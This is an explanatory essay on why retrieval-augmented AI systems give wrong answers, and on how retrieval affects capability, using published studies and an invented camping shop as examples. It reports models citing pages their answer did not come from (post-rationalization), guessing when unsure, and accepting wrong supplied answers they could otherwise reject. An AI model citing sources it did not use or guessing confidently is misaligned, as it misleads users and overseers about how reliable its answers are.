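One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text matched the question well but lacked the answer, because it listed actresses without their roles in the series.

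Raising the limit on text sent to the model from 2,000 tokens to 6,000 made the passages enough to answer the question somewhat more often, but going to 10,000 added almost nothing. These question sets are hard, though, and a shop whose system searches a hundred help pages should do much better.

### The right passage arrives with distracting ones

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 20 passages with each question, only one of which contained the answer. The model answered about 76% of the questions correctly when that passage came first, but about 54% when it was in the middle. It got 56% without any passages, so retrieval didn't help when the passage with the answer was in the middle.

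The kind of distraction matters too. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* (2024) that on-topic passages that lacked the answer lowered accuracy, while random passages sometimes raised it. This is a problem for retriever design, because the wrong passages a good retriever returns closely resemble the right one. Newer models handle long prompts better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, so the effect is probably smaller now.

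### The source is wrong

The basic design has no step that checks whether a passage is true. Chirag Shah, who studies online search at the University of Washington, discussed the glue-on-pizza answer in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*. He pointed out that a relevant page can be wrong, and "the generation part of the process doesn't question that". The article also warns that a system with two versions of a handbook may blend them. In the same way, Tarnbrook's chatbot could offer refunds for 30 days and store credit until day 60, a policy the shop never had.

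A model might catch some false sources by comparing them with what it learned in training. Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested something close to this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They first had each model solve arithmetic problems many times without help, to find its most common mistake on each one. Then they gave it the problems along with a wrong answer that appeared to come from the user or from a tool such as a calculator.

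Suppose that a model working out 4 × 28 + 15 often writes 137 instead of 127. Kawada and Kellis tested whether models accept a supplied answer more often when it matches a typical mistake of their own, like this 137, than when it is another wrong answer about as far from the truth. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the comparison answers 6% of the time. All nine models were more easily misled by their own typical mistakes, and two large Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time.

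The percentages may not apply to RAG, since the wrong answers did not come from retrieved documents. But the pattern is a bad sign for answer engines, whose models were trained largely on the same web they search. A misconception that dominates the search results was probably also common in the training text, so the model's memory is less useful for catching these errors than rarer ones.

### The model misreads a good source

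In May 2024, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell asked Google how many Muslim presidents the United States had had. The AI Overview answered that there had been one, Barack Hussein Obama. Obama is a Christian, and the system had drawn on an academic book chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" Mitchell told MIT Technology Review that the system had interpreted the chapter to mean exactly the opposite of what it meant.

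The National (2024) reported that the overview also referred to a Wikipedia page on religious affiliation. Google took the answer down. In its account of that month's errors, Google acknowledged that AI Overviews had misinterpreted language on web pages in a small number of cases. Outsiders can't tell which part of the chapter the model received. If the software passed on the chapter's title without its text, the way it split the chapter was partly to blame.

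Joren and colleagues measured how often models fail even when the passages they are given contain enough information. They used 115 hand-labelled questions. The passages were sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for the other 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Declined, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
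| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude's 3.2% represents only two questions, so the exact figures are imprecise, and all of these models date from 2024. Still, every model made errors even when the passages were sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not have eliminated them. In the larger question sets, some mistakes came from failing to combine facts or do arithmetic. Others occurred where the source disagreed with the official answer, so the model may have read the source correctly.

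### The model answers from memory instead

A model can also ignore a clear passage. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla et al., 2021) tested this by replacing the answer in a passage with a different name. Given a passage altered to say, for example, that the United States fought Taiwan in the First World War, some models still answered "Germany", which is true but was no longer in the passage. Larger models did this more often. Models whose training examples included altered passages relied less on memory and did better on unfamiliar question sets.

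The same problem may explain some of the outdated leaders that Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system named even with the newer Wikipedia index.

Newer models seem to err more often in the other direction. Kawada and Kellis describe how a supplied answer changes a model's preferences with a formula that simplifies to:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + e

The log-odds are the logarithm of how many times more probable the supplied answer is than the correct one. The contribution of the new evidence is e, and w is the weight on the model's earlier estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, w would be 1. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, and it was lower when the supplied answer came from a tool than from a user.

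Suppose a model initially assigns the correct answer 20 times the probability of a wrong one, so the old log-odds of the wrong answer are about −3. A source then supplies the wrong answer with e equal to 2. If these are the only two possible answers, the wrong one ends up with a probability of 27% when w is 1 and 69% when w is 0.4. In the second case, the model switches to the wrong answer even though the evidence was too weak to justify the change.

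Developers therefore can't solve the problem simply by telling a model to rely on the passages it retrieves. That instruction helps when the model's memory is out of date, but it does harm when the retrieved document is outdated, as *Stale-Document Poisoning* found.

### The model answers without enough information

When the passages don't contain the answer, a system should search again or decline. The 2020 RAG system always answered, and was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. The 2024 models in the table declined at least half of the questions with insufficient passages, but still gave wrong answers to 15% to 40% of them.

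Joren and colleagues also found that retrieval made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%. Much of this drop is an improvement, since a model that has found the answer should give it. But the researchers suspect that any retrieved text makes a model more confident, even when the text doesn't help.

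A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the passages suffice for 85% of questions, and the system gets 3% of those wrong. For the other 15%, it gets half wrong. The total error rate is:

0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.0255 + 0.075 ≈ 10%

Three-quarters of the errors come from the 15% of questions with insufficient passages. The table compares three ways to improve the system.

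| Change | Total error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1% |
| Reading improves, so that errors with sufficient passages fall from 3% to 1% | 8.4% |
| Retrieval improves, so that passages suffice for 95% of questions | 5.4% |
| The system declines more often, so that errors with insufficient passages fall from 50% to 10% | 4.1% |

Whether declining more often is the best way to reduce errors depends on the model. If the retrieved passages are sufficient for 85% of questions, the error rates Joren and colleagues measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a total error rate of about 8%. Two-thirds of those errors come from questions with insufficient passages, so declining more often would help most. With GPT-4o's rates, the total is about 13%, but more than four-fifths of the errors occur when the passages are sufficient. A developer using GPT-4o should first improve how well it reads the passages.

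The calculation also leaves out the correct answers that a more cautious system would withhold. On the three larger question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the model filled a gap from memory. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse but didn't say that the game belonged to Mickey's series, though most people would have inferred it.

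### The link did not produce the claim

A citation can be correct even though the model never used the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. The model answers from parametric memory and then finds a passage that seems to agree. Asked for the capital of Germany, it might answer "Berlin" from memory and cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word appears there. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the page supports the claim and influenced what the model wrote. Faithfulness usually means only that the answer matches its source.

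They tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained for RAG, on questions from Natural Questions.

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and added citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
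4. The researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for the phrase.

Two or three stray words at the end of a passage aren't evidence for anything, so a model that cites the passage for them is probably just matching words. When the researchers added such a phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of the cases where the phrase reappeared in its answer. The figure rose to 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

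The paper's abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, which overstates the result. The researchers tested only one model, and the 57% comes from passages they had altered to elicit unfaithful citations, not from ordinary citations. The experiment does show that an answer can link to a source it didn't come from.

If the page supports the claim, a reader checking one fact may not care how the model reached it, but the system's operator should. If Tarnbrook's chatbot answers "14 days" from memory and then links to the returns page, the page supports the answer until the shop changes the return period to 10 days. The chatbot may then keep answering "14 days" and linking to a page that contradicts it.

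When the software looks for links only after the model has finished writing, the linked page cannot have influenced the answer at all.

### Why models guess

OpenAI argues that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

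OpenAI's researchers also apply their analysis to models with search. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess might still earn a point on a test. The researchers doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will change developers' behaviour while the main tests reward guessing, so they want to change how the main tests are scored.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis already scores one of its tests differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess is worth an average of 0.3 points on an ordinary test, but 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on this one. Guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than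 wrong.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully correct, which also include partly correct answers and cases where the model declined to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

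The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so a model that gets 60 out of 100 right and has a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers. The test also gives models no search or other tools, so the rates don't show how often a product with search makes things up. They measure whether a model declines to answer when its memory fails, and it may behave differently when the passages it retrieves are inadequate. But the range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers of advanced models have a good deal of control over how much their models guess.

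Declining to answer can reduce hallucinations, but it also makes a chatbot less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions acceptably. Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of the questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini each declined about half of the questions, and few customers would keep using a chatbot that did that.

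### Checking the passages

Some remedies add a check between retrieval and the answer. In *Self-RAG* (2023), Asai, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 models to do the checking. As the model writes, it can produce a marker that makes the software retrieve passages. It then writes a possible next sentence from each passage and adds markers that rate whether the passage is relevant and supports the sentence, and how useful the sentence is. The software uses these ratings to choose a sentence.

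The version with 7 billion parameters answered 55% of questions about obscure subjects correctly, compared with 38% for an ordinary Llama 2 of the same size with retrieval. A Llama 2 trained on the same examples without the markers scored 49%, so the markers accounted for only part of the gain.

Yan, Gu and colleagues used a separate checker in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), a small model that scores the retrieved passages before the generator receives them. If at least one passage scores well, the software removes irrelevant parts and passes on the rest. If all of them score badly, it discards them and searches the web. For scores in between, it uses both the filtered passages and web results. With a generator from the Self-RAG project, this raised accuracy on the obscure questions from 53% to 60%, and the share of supported facts in biographies from 59% to 74%. The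 checker wasn't responsible for all of this improvement, because web search also gave the system information that ordinary retrieval lacked.

Both methods mainly judge relevance, and a relevant passage may still be insufficient. The list of actresses would probably pass a relevance check.

### Checking the answer

Other systems check the draft. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model write an answer, list questions that would test its claims, answer those questions separately and revise the draft. The share of supported facts in its biographies rose from 56% to 71%, though the revised biographies contained about a quarter fewer facts. The model checked its claims against its own memory, but a RAG system can use the same procedure with retrieved passages.

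Making the check a separate step matters. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles in which each solution must satisfy a list of conditions, so a solution is hard to find but can be checked by going through the list. When asked to check wrong solutions and allowed to show their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of them. But when the models were asked to solve the puzzles and given the same wrong solutions as suggested answers, all twelve adopted them at least 93% of the time. Qwen3 32B adopted every wrong solution, even though it rejected all of them when asked to check.

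A model that can spot an error therefore won't necessarily do so while answering. Developers can have the software request a check and block any answer that fails. Longer reasoning may also help. On science problems, the rate at which Gemma 4 31B adopted wrong answers fell from 45% to 21% when it reasoned for longer. Most of the other models did very little reasoning, so the results may understate how well products that reason at length can resist a bad source.

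### Teaching a system to decline

The obvious way to make a model decline more often is to train it on examples where "I don't know" is the right answer. Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B, replacing the answers in 20% of its 2,000 training examples with "I don't know". They chose those examples at random in one version, and only from examples with insufficient passages in another.

Both attempts backfired. On MuSiQue, the untrained model declined 11.8% of the questions and got 59.4% wrong. After training on "I don't know" for insufficient passages, it declined only 2.2% and got 74.8% wrong, probably because the other 80% of the examples had taught it to answer everything. A version trained without any "I don't know" examples never declined. One small model and 2,000 examples are not enough to rule out this kind of training, and Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate suggests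 that a large developer can do much better.

Joren and colleagues had more success when they left the generator unchanged and added a separate program to decide whether to show its answer. The program combines the generator's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right with a label for whether the passages are sufficient, and withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. Compared with using the generator's estimate alone, this raised the share of shown answers that were correct by 2% to 10% in the better cases. It made no difference for Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, where the model was seldom right.

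The operator can also set the threshold to suit the use. A hospital might accept many refusals to avoid a few errors, while Tarnbrook might want the system to answer more questions about tent sizes and fewer about refunds. Google made a similar but cruder choice after the errors of May 2024. It restricted AI Overviews for queries where they had been unhelpful and added further limits for health queries, so users got the ordinary list of links for those searches.

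## Does retrieval make models more capable, or only more accurate?

Retrieval may make a model more accurate on questions it would have attempted anyway. It may also make the model more capable, by letting it answer questions about information it never had, such as yesterday's news or a firm's files, or do research that takes many searches. It is easy to credit retrieval with an improvement that comes from a better model, so each kind of gain needs its own comparison to rule that out.

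Researchers can measure retrieval's effect on mistakes by turning search on and off in the same model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and o3. Even then, the reason for a gain may be unclear. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) gives three possible explanations. The passages may contain new information, they may make information from training easier to use, or the model may benefit from the extra computation that a longer input requires. Researchers can test the first two by controlling whether the model has already trained on the passages, and the third by giving a model without retrieval extra computation of another kind.

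When information is new or private, comparing a model with and without search proves little, because a model that has never processed Tarnbrook's returns policy can only guess at it. A fairer test compares retrieval with training the same model on the same documents. In the 2023 comparison using Mistral 7B, the model scored 88% with retrieval and 59% after training.

For research, the comparison has to separate the effect of searching from the effect of training the model to search. This requires testing the same trained model with no search, with one search and with no limit on searches.

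### Looking up the next word

Before RAG had a name, researchers at Stanford and Facebook used retrieval to improve a model's basic ability to predict text. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues called their system kNN-LM, short for "k-nearest-neighbour language model", in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019).

They ran a collection of text through a trained model once. For every token, they stored an embedding of the words leading up to it, along with the token itself. When the model later had to predict a word, the software found the 1,024 stored contexts most similar to the current one and checked which tokens had followed them. Tokens from closer contexts counted for more. The system then mixed the two predictions:

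P(word) = λ · P(word from neighbours) + (1 − λ) · P(word from model)

The best value of λ on the main test was 0.25. If the model gives "Dickens" a probability of 0.04 and the neighbours give it 0.8, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.23.

Researchers measure this kind of prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, kNN-LM cut perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it looked up only text the model had already trained on. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens that could look up 3 billion reached 13.73, while the same design trained on all 3 billion without lookup reached 15.17. Looking up the larger set of text improved predictions more than training on it did, especially for names and facts.

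However, *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement without any retrieval, by combining two sets of numbers that the model already computes. Lower perplexity also doesn't mean that a model can answer more questions.

### RETRO and its 25-fold claim

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing an embedding for every token in Wikipedia would take about 15 terabytes. The paper's system, RETRO, developed at Google's AI lab DeepMind, stored text in chunks of 64 tokens instead.

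1. Before training, software embeds every chunk in the database with a BERT network whose weights never change. It stores each chunk together with the 64 tokens that came next in the original document.
2. The software also divides the text that the model is working on into chunks. When one chunk is complete, it finds the most similar chunks in the database.
3. A small encoder network turns those chunks and their continuations into lists of numbers.
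4. While the model predicts the next chunk, about a third of its layers combine these numbers with their own calculations. For each token, such a layer computes how relevant each retrieved token is and takes a weighted average. Borgeaud and colleagues call this chunked cross-attention.
5. At the end of that chunk, the software searches again.

The retrieved passages therefore enter partway through the network and change every 64 tokens, rather than appearing in the prompt, as they do in the Tarnbrook example.

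With 7.5 billion parameters and a database of almost 2 trillion tokens, RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which had about 25 times as many parameters. The comparison used the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. After further training to answer Natural Questions, RETRO scored 45.5, compared with 30.4 for a similar model without retrieval and 51.4 for the earlier Fusion-in-Decoder. Retrieval didn't improve RETRO's predictions on the Pile's mathematics problems.

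The figure of 25 comes from comparing RETRO with other companies' models, which were trained on different data. RETRO's gain over DeepMind's own models without retrieval was about the same as the gain from making the model ten times larger.

Copying may partly explain both figures. If a test document also appears in the database, the model can predict it by repeating the retrieved text. On one set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 22.96 to 3.92 with the full database, and Borgeaud and colleagues acknowledged that this was partly because their filter had missed overlapping text. But RETRO still had an advantage on passages with little overlap, so they concluded that it was doing more than copying.

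Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, disputed this after building a smaller version of RETRO. They checked each token separately and found that almost all the improvement came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved text. On the remaining tokens, retrieval made predictions slightly worse overall. Their database was about a fortieth the size of DeepMind's, so a full-sized RETRO might behave differently. Copying from retrieved text is useful when the answer to a question is a name in the passage, but it is a narrower ability than the comparison with GPT-3 suggested.

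DeepMind had not released RETRO's code or trained models, so outsiders couldn't settle the matter by testing RETRO itself. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), Wang, Ping and colleagues rebuilt it with up to 9.5 billion parameters and a database of 330 billion tokens. They trained ordinary GPT-style models on the same text for comparison.

| Parameters | Perplexity without retrieval | Perplexity with RETRO |
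|---|---|---|
| 148 million | 17.76 | 12.99 |
| 410 million | 13.18 | 10.06 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.18 | 8.10 |

Each RETRO model in the first two rows did slightly better than the ordinary model one row below it. In this version, retrieval helped about as much as making the model three or four times larger, rather than 25 times larger. The smaller database may explain some of the difference. RETRO did better than the ordinary models on tasks that needed knowledge and about the same on others.

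The rebuilt RETRO scored 40.9 on Natural Questions, below the 45.5 of DeepMind's original. A variant called RETRO++ raised this to 54.1 by putting the most relevant passage directly into the text that the model continues, as ordinary RAG does.

### Atlas and larger indexes

In 2022, Meta tested whether retrieval could help a smaller model learn a task from a few examples, an ability that had seemed to require enormous models. Its system, *Atlas*, had 11 billion parameters and read retrieved passages using Fusion-in-Decoder. With 64 example questions, it scored 42.4% on Natural Questions, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6%. Atlas had an advantage because it was fine-tuned on the examples, whereas PaLM only received them in its prompt.

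Atlas did less well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that tests reasoning as well as knowledge. It scored 47.9% with five examples per subject. Chinchilla, a larger DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 67.5%.

Retrieval did help Atlas on the exam. When the researchers trained one model on the examples from all the subjects together, it scored 56.4% with retrieval and 43.5% without. They then read the passages retrieved for 50 correct answers. In 26% of cases, a passage contained everything needed, and in another 44%, the passages gave some useful background. In 28%, nothing in the passages made the question obviously easier, so the model may not have needed them.

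Shao, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, using a much larger index of 1.4 trillion tokens. On two sets of factual questions, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and retrieval beat the 13-billion-parameter version without it. On MMLU and a medical exam, the smaller model never beat the larger one, even with retrieval. The researchers suspected that these exams required more reasoning and that the index lacked the right medical sources.

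These systems could retrieve text that their models had not trained on, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from new information. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes and let them retrieve from the same collections of text they had trained on. Without retrieval, the models would have needed about five times as much training computation, on average, to reach the same MMLU scores. The largest model would have needed 2.9 times as much, so retrieval still helped, but the benefit shrank as models improved.

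Fang and colleagues also tested whether extra computation could explain the gain. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question several times, with and without retrieval, and took the most common answer.

| | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 71.6% | 48.7% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 55.9% |
| Retrieval | 77.7% | 56.8% |
| Retrieval and majority vote | 81.0% | 64.3% |

In mathematics, voting among repeated attempts helped almost as much as retrieval, but combining them helped more than either did alone, so retrieval added something that repeated attempts didn't. Some of that benefit may have come from finding the test questions, because 32% of MATH-500 appeared in the collections. When the researchers removed passages that overlapped with the questions, retrieval helped less but still helped. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, retrieval raised the same model's score from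 1.5% to 74.0%.

In 2026, *To Memorize or to Retrieve* compared retrieving familiar text with retrieving new text. Familiar text gave 72% to 92% of the improvement. On general-knowledge tests, retrieval seems to work mostly by supplying information the model had failed to retain or use. The result doesn't apply to a firm's private files, where all the information is new to the model.

In the same experiments, retrieval raised accuracy more in larger models, which are better at using what they retrieve. This fits Kiela's experience after the 2020 RAG paper. He told Madrona that his team had tried to build a light model that could reason but relied on a retriever for all its facts. He said getting that to work "turned out to be quite difficult".

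### From one search to many

All these systems retrieved on a fixed schedule, no matter how many times they searched, and the model could not decide to look for something else. Kiela calls the simple version passive retrieval, because the system always searches, usually with the user's exact wording. In active retrieval, the model decides whether to search, where to look and what to try if the results are poor.

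Suppose an employee at Tarnbrook asks whether the warranty on the shop's best-selling stove covers the part the manufacturer recalled in spring. A single search would probably return general pages on stoves and warranties, because the question doesn't name the stove. A search agent would go through a loop like this one.

1. The model plans what it needs: the name of the stove, the recalled part and the warranty terms.
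2. It searches the sales reports and reads that the best-seller is the Ridgeline 2.
3. It searches for "Ridgeline 2 recall" and reads that the manufacturer recalled the fuel valve.
4. It searches for the Ridgeline 2 warranty and finds that fuel valves have separate terms on another page.
5. It searches for that page, reads it and answers.

The queries in steps 3 to 5 depend on what the model has just read. Better ranking of the first search can't replace them.

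WebGPT had worked this way in 2021, but OpenAI had to pay people to demonstrate browsing and compare answers. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search, with only questions and their known answers as training data. The model writes out its reasoning and, to search, puts a query between special markers. The software then pauses the model, runs the search, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model marks a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

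The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, and nobody labels which queries are good. In one of the training methods Jin and colleagues used, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the rest are 0.25 below. Training makes the reasoning and queries in the successful attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. Over many questions, searches that tend to lead to right answers become more common.

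Training excludes the retrieved passages because they come from the search engine, not the model. Otherwise, the model could learn to produce text that looks like search results.

A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 41% higher than ordinary RAG methods using the same retriever, on average across seven question sets, four of which require combining several facts. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 20% higher. These gains are relative, so a 41% gain would raise a score of 30 to about 42. They also combine the effects of repeated searching and the training. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also trained a model to search without giving it worked examples of reasoning to copy.

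This reward makes a model better at finding answers but does little to make it honest. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, as in the tests OpenAI criticized. A correct guess with no support in the retrieved pages scores as high as a well-researched answer.

### Deep research and BrowseComp

OpenAI launched a search agent called deep research in February 2025. A user asked one question, and the agent searched many sites and wrote a report with citations. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the model as an early version of o3 optimized for web browsing. The model could also read PDFs and images, and write Python code to analyse data. OpenAI trained it on tasks that required a browser and Python, using the reinforcement learning methods behind its earlier reasoning model, o1. Google and Perplexity sold similar products.

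OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* reports that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1. But deep research had a newer model and Python as well as a browser, so the comparison doesn't show how much the browser contributed.

In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, a test meant for this kind of system. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), an agent may have to go through tens or even hundreds of websites. People answered only 29.2% of the questions within two hours, and 86.4% of those answers were correct, so they got about a quarter of all the questions right.

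The table combines launch results from Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* with the GPT-4o browsing score from Sam Bent's *BrowseComp*.

| System | Browsing | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Near zero |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.9% |
| o1 | No | Nearly 10% |
| Deep research | Yes | 51.5% |

Browsing was enough for GPT-4o to do very well on SimpleQA, where one good search often finds the answer, but it made almost no difference on BrowseComp. There, o1 did better without a browser than GPT-4o did with one, presumably by working through the clues from memory. Deep research, which combined strong reasoning with training in how to search, got about half the questions right. Its score is the best evidence here that retrieval can make a model more capable, but only when the model can use it well.

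The table exaggerates GPT-4o's weakness. As *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains, BrowseComp's creators had checked that ChatGPT could not solve the questions, with or without browsing, so its low score partly reflects how they chose the questions. They had also tested the questions on an early version of deep research. Running deep research with its browser turned off would separate the effect of search from that of better reasoning, but that comparison is missing.

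Scores have since risen quickly. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard, listed these results earlier in 2026:

| Model | Developer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 86.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 84.4% |

By October, Steel.dev ranked Claude Opus 5 fourth, at 90.8%. Small differences between models mean little because the developers ran the test differently. Kimi, for example, used a swarm of agents, and Gemini had Python as well as search. The questions have also been public since 2025, so some answers may be in the models' training data. But the increase from 51.5% to over 90% is so large that differences in set-up probably don't explain most of it. Deep research had already got about twice as many questions right as people did, and the best models now get more than three times as many,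 at least on this test of short facts.

### Do longer prompts make retrieval obsolete?

The case against retrieval is that it exists only because models once had small context windows, meaning they could process little text at a time. Some models can now process a million tokens, so a modest collection of documents fits in the prompt and needs no retriever.

In the comparisons by Li, Li and colleagues and in *LaRA*, models given whole documents often did at least as well as models given retrieved passages, which gives this argument some support. But both studies had to use texts that fitted into the prompt, so they couldn't test collections too large to fit, where retrieval is most needed. Shao and colleagues' index, for example, would fill a million-token window 1.4 million times.

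Kiela told Madrona that choosing between retrieval and long contexts is a false choice: "Those are the same thing". Both give a model the right information when there is more than it can process, either by enlarging the context or by selecting what goes into it. He recommended using both, with as long a window as possible. He also said in 2025 that simply growing the context "doesn't really work yet", but he was selling retrieval systems at the time, and models have since become better at using long prompts. His broader point doesn't depend on models using long prompts poorly, because a larger window still has a limit and processing everything in it costs money.

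Current products use both retrieval and long context windows. According to Kiela, ChatGPT sometimes selects the method without involving the user, so it may process a short report whole but search a large collection. Search agents depend on long windows even more than ordinary RAG does, because they accumulate text as they work. An agent that reads 40 web pages of 3,000 tokens each collects 120,000 tokens, about thirty times what the model behind ChatGPT could process at once in March 2023. With that model, the agent would have had to discard or summarize almost everything it had read before it could search again.

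## Did research on factuality mainly expand what models could be deployed to do?

The word "mainly" could refer to intent, meaning that researchers who talked about truthfulness were really trying to build more useful products. It could refer to cause, meaning that the largest effect of their work, whatever their motives, was to let companies use models for more tasks. It could also be a value judgment that the extra deployment did more harm than the extra accuracy did good.

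Papers, announcements and acknowledgements are reasonable evidence of intent, and in this field they show mixed motives. They are much weaker evidence of what the research caused, which depends on what companies would have built without it. Judging its value requires comparing AI answers with whatever people would have relied on instead. Someone can therefore believe everything Jacob Hilton wrote about why he built WebGPT and still think OpenAI shouldn't have built it.

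### Capability spillover

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika used the term "capabilities externality" for an improvement in a model's general accuracy or reasoning that occurs as a side effect of improving some measure of safety. The term covers what a model can do, but not the uses companies can sell it for. Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't consider these externalities good or bad in themselves, because a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes but is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

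Suppose that Tarnbrook, the invented camping shop, tries two ways of making its chatbot more truthful, and tests each on 100 questions.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Declines when unsure | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Uses retrieval | 90 | 5 | 5 |

Both changes remove 15 wrong answers. The cautious version answers nothing that the original couldn't, so it has no capabilities externality. The version with retrieval also answers 20 more questions correctly.

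Truthfulness was one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples. They divided it into accuracy, calibration (having confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty (asserting only what one believes). They advised researchers who wanted a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty, because capability tests also measure accuracy. They also advised researchers to report how any new method affects general capabilities.

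Retrieval mostly improves accuracy, which makes it a good candidate for spillover, but their measure could miss much of the effect. Connecting a model to a firm's handbook doesn't change the model's weights, so a test without the handbook would show no change in capability. With the handbook, though, the model can do a job for which it was useless before.

Their advice also doesn't fully address deployment. Tarnbrook's cautious version contains no more knowledge than the original, but it is wrong a quarter as often, so the shop might be willing to put it on the website for the first time.

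### How better answers can mean more wrong answers

A simple model shows why fewer errors lead to more use. Suppose each answer brings a benefit b, such as staff time saved, and each wrong answer does harm h. If e is the error rate, automating the task is worthwhile when:

e < b / h

At a 20% error rate, this holds if an error does less than 5 times as much harm as an answer does good. At 5%, the limit rises to 20 times.

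Suppose each automated answer saves Tarnbrook $1, while a wrong answer about tent sizes costs $3 in return postage and a wrongly promised refund costs $15. At a 20% error rate, the shop saves money by automating questions about tent sizes but not refunds. At 5%, automating both saves money. If bad advice about a leaking gas stove costs $10,000 on average, the error rate on that subject would have to fall below 0.01% for automation to save money.

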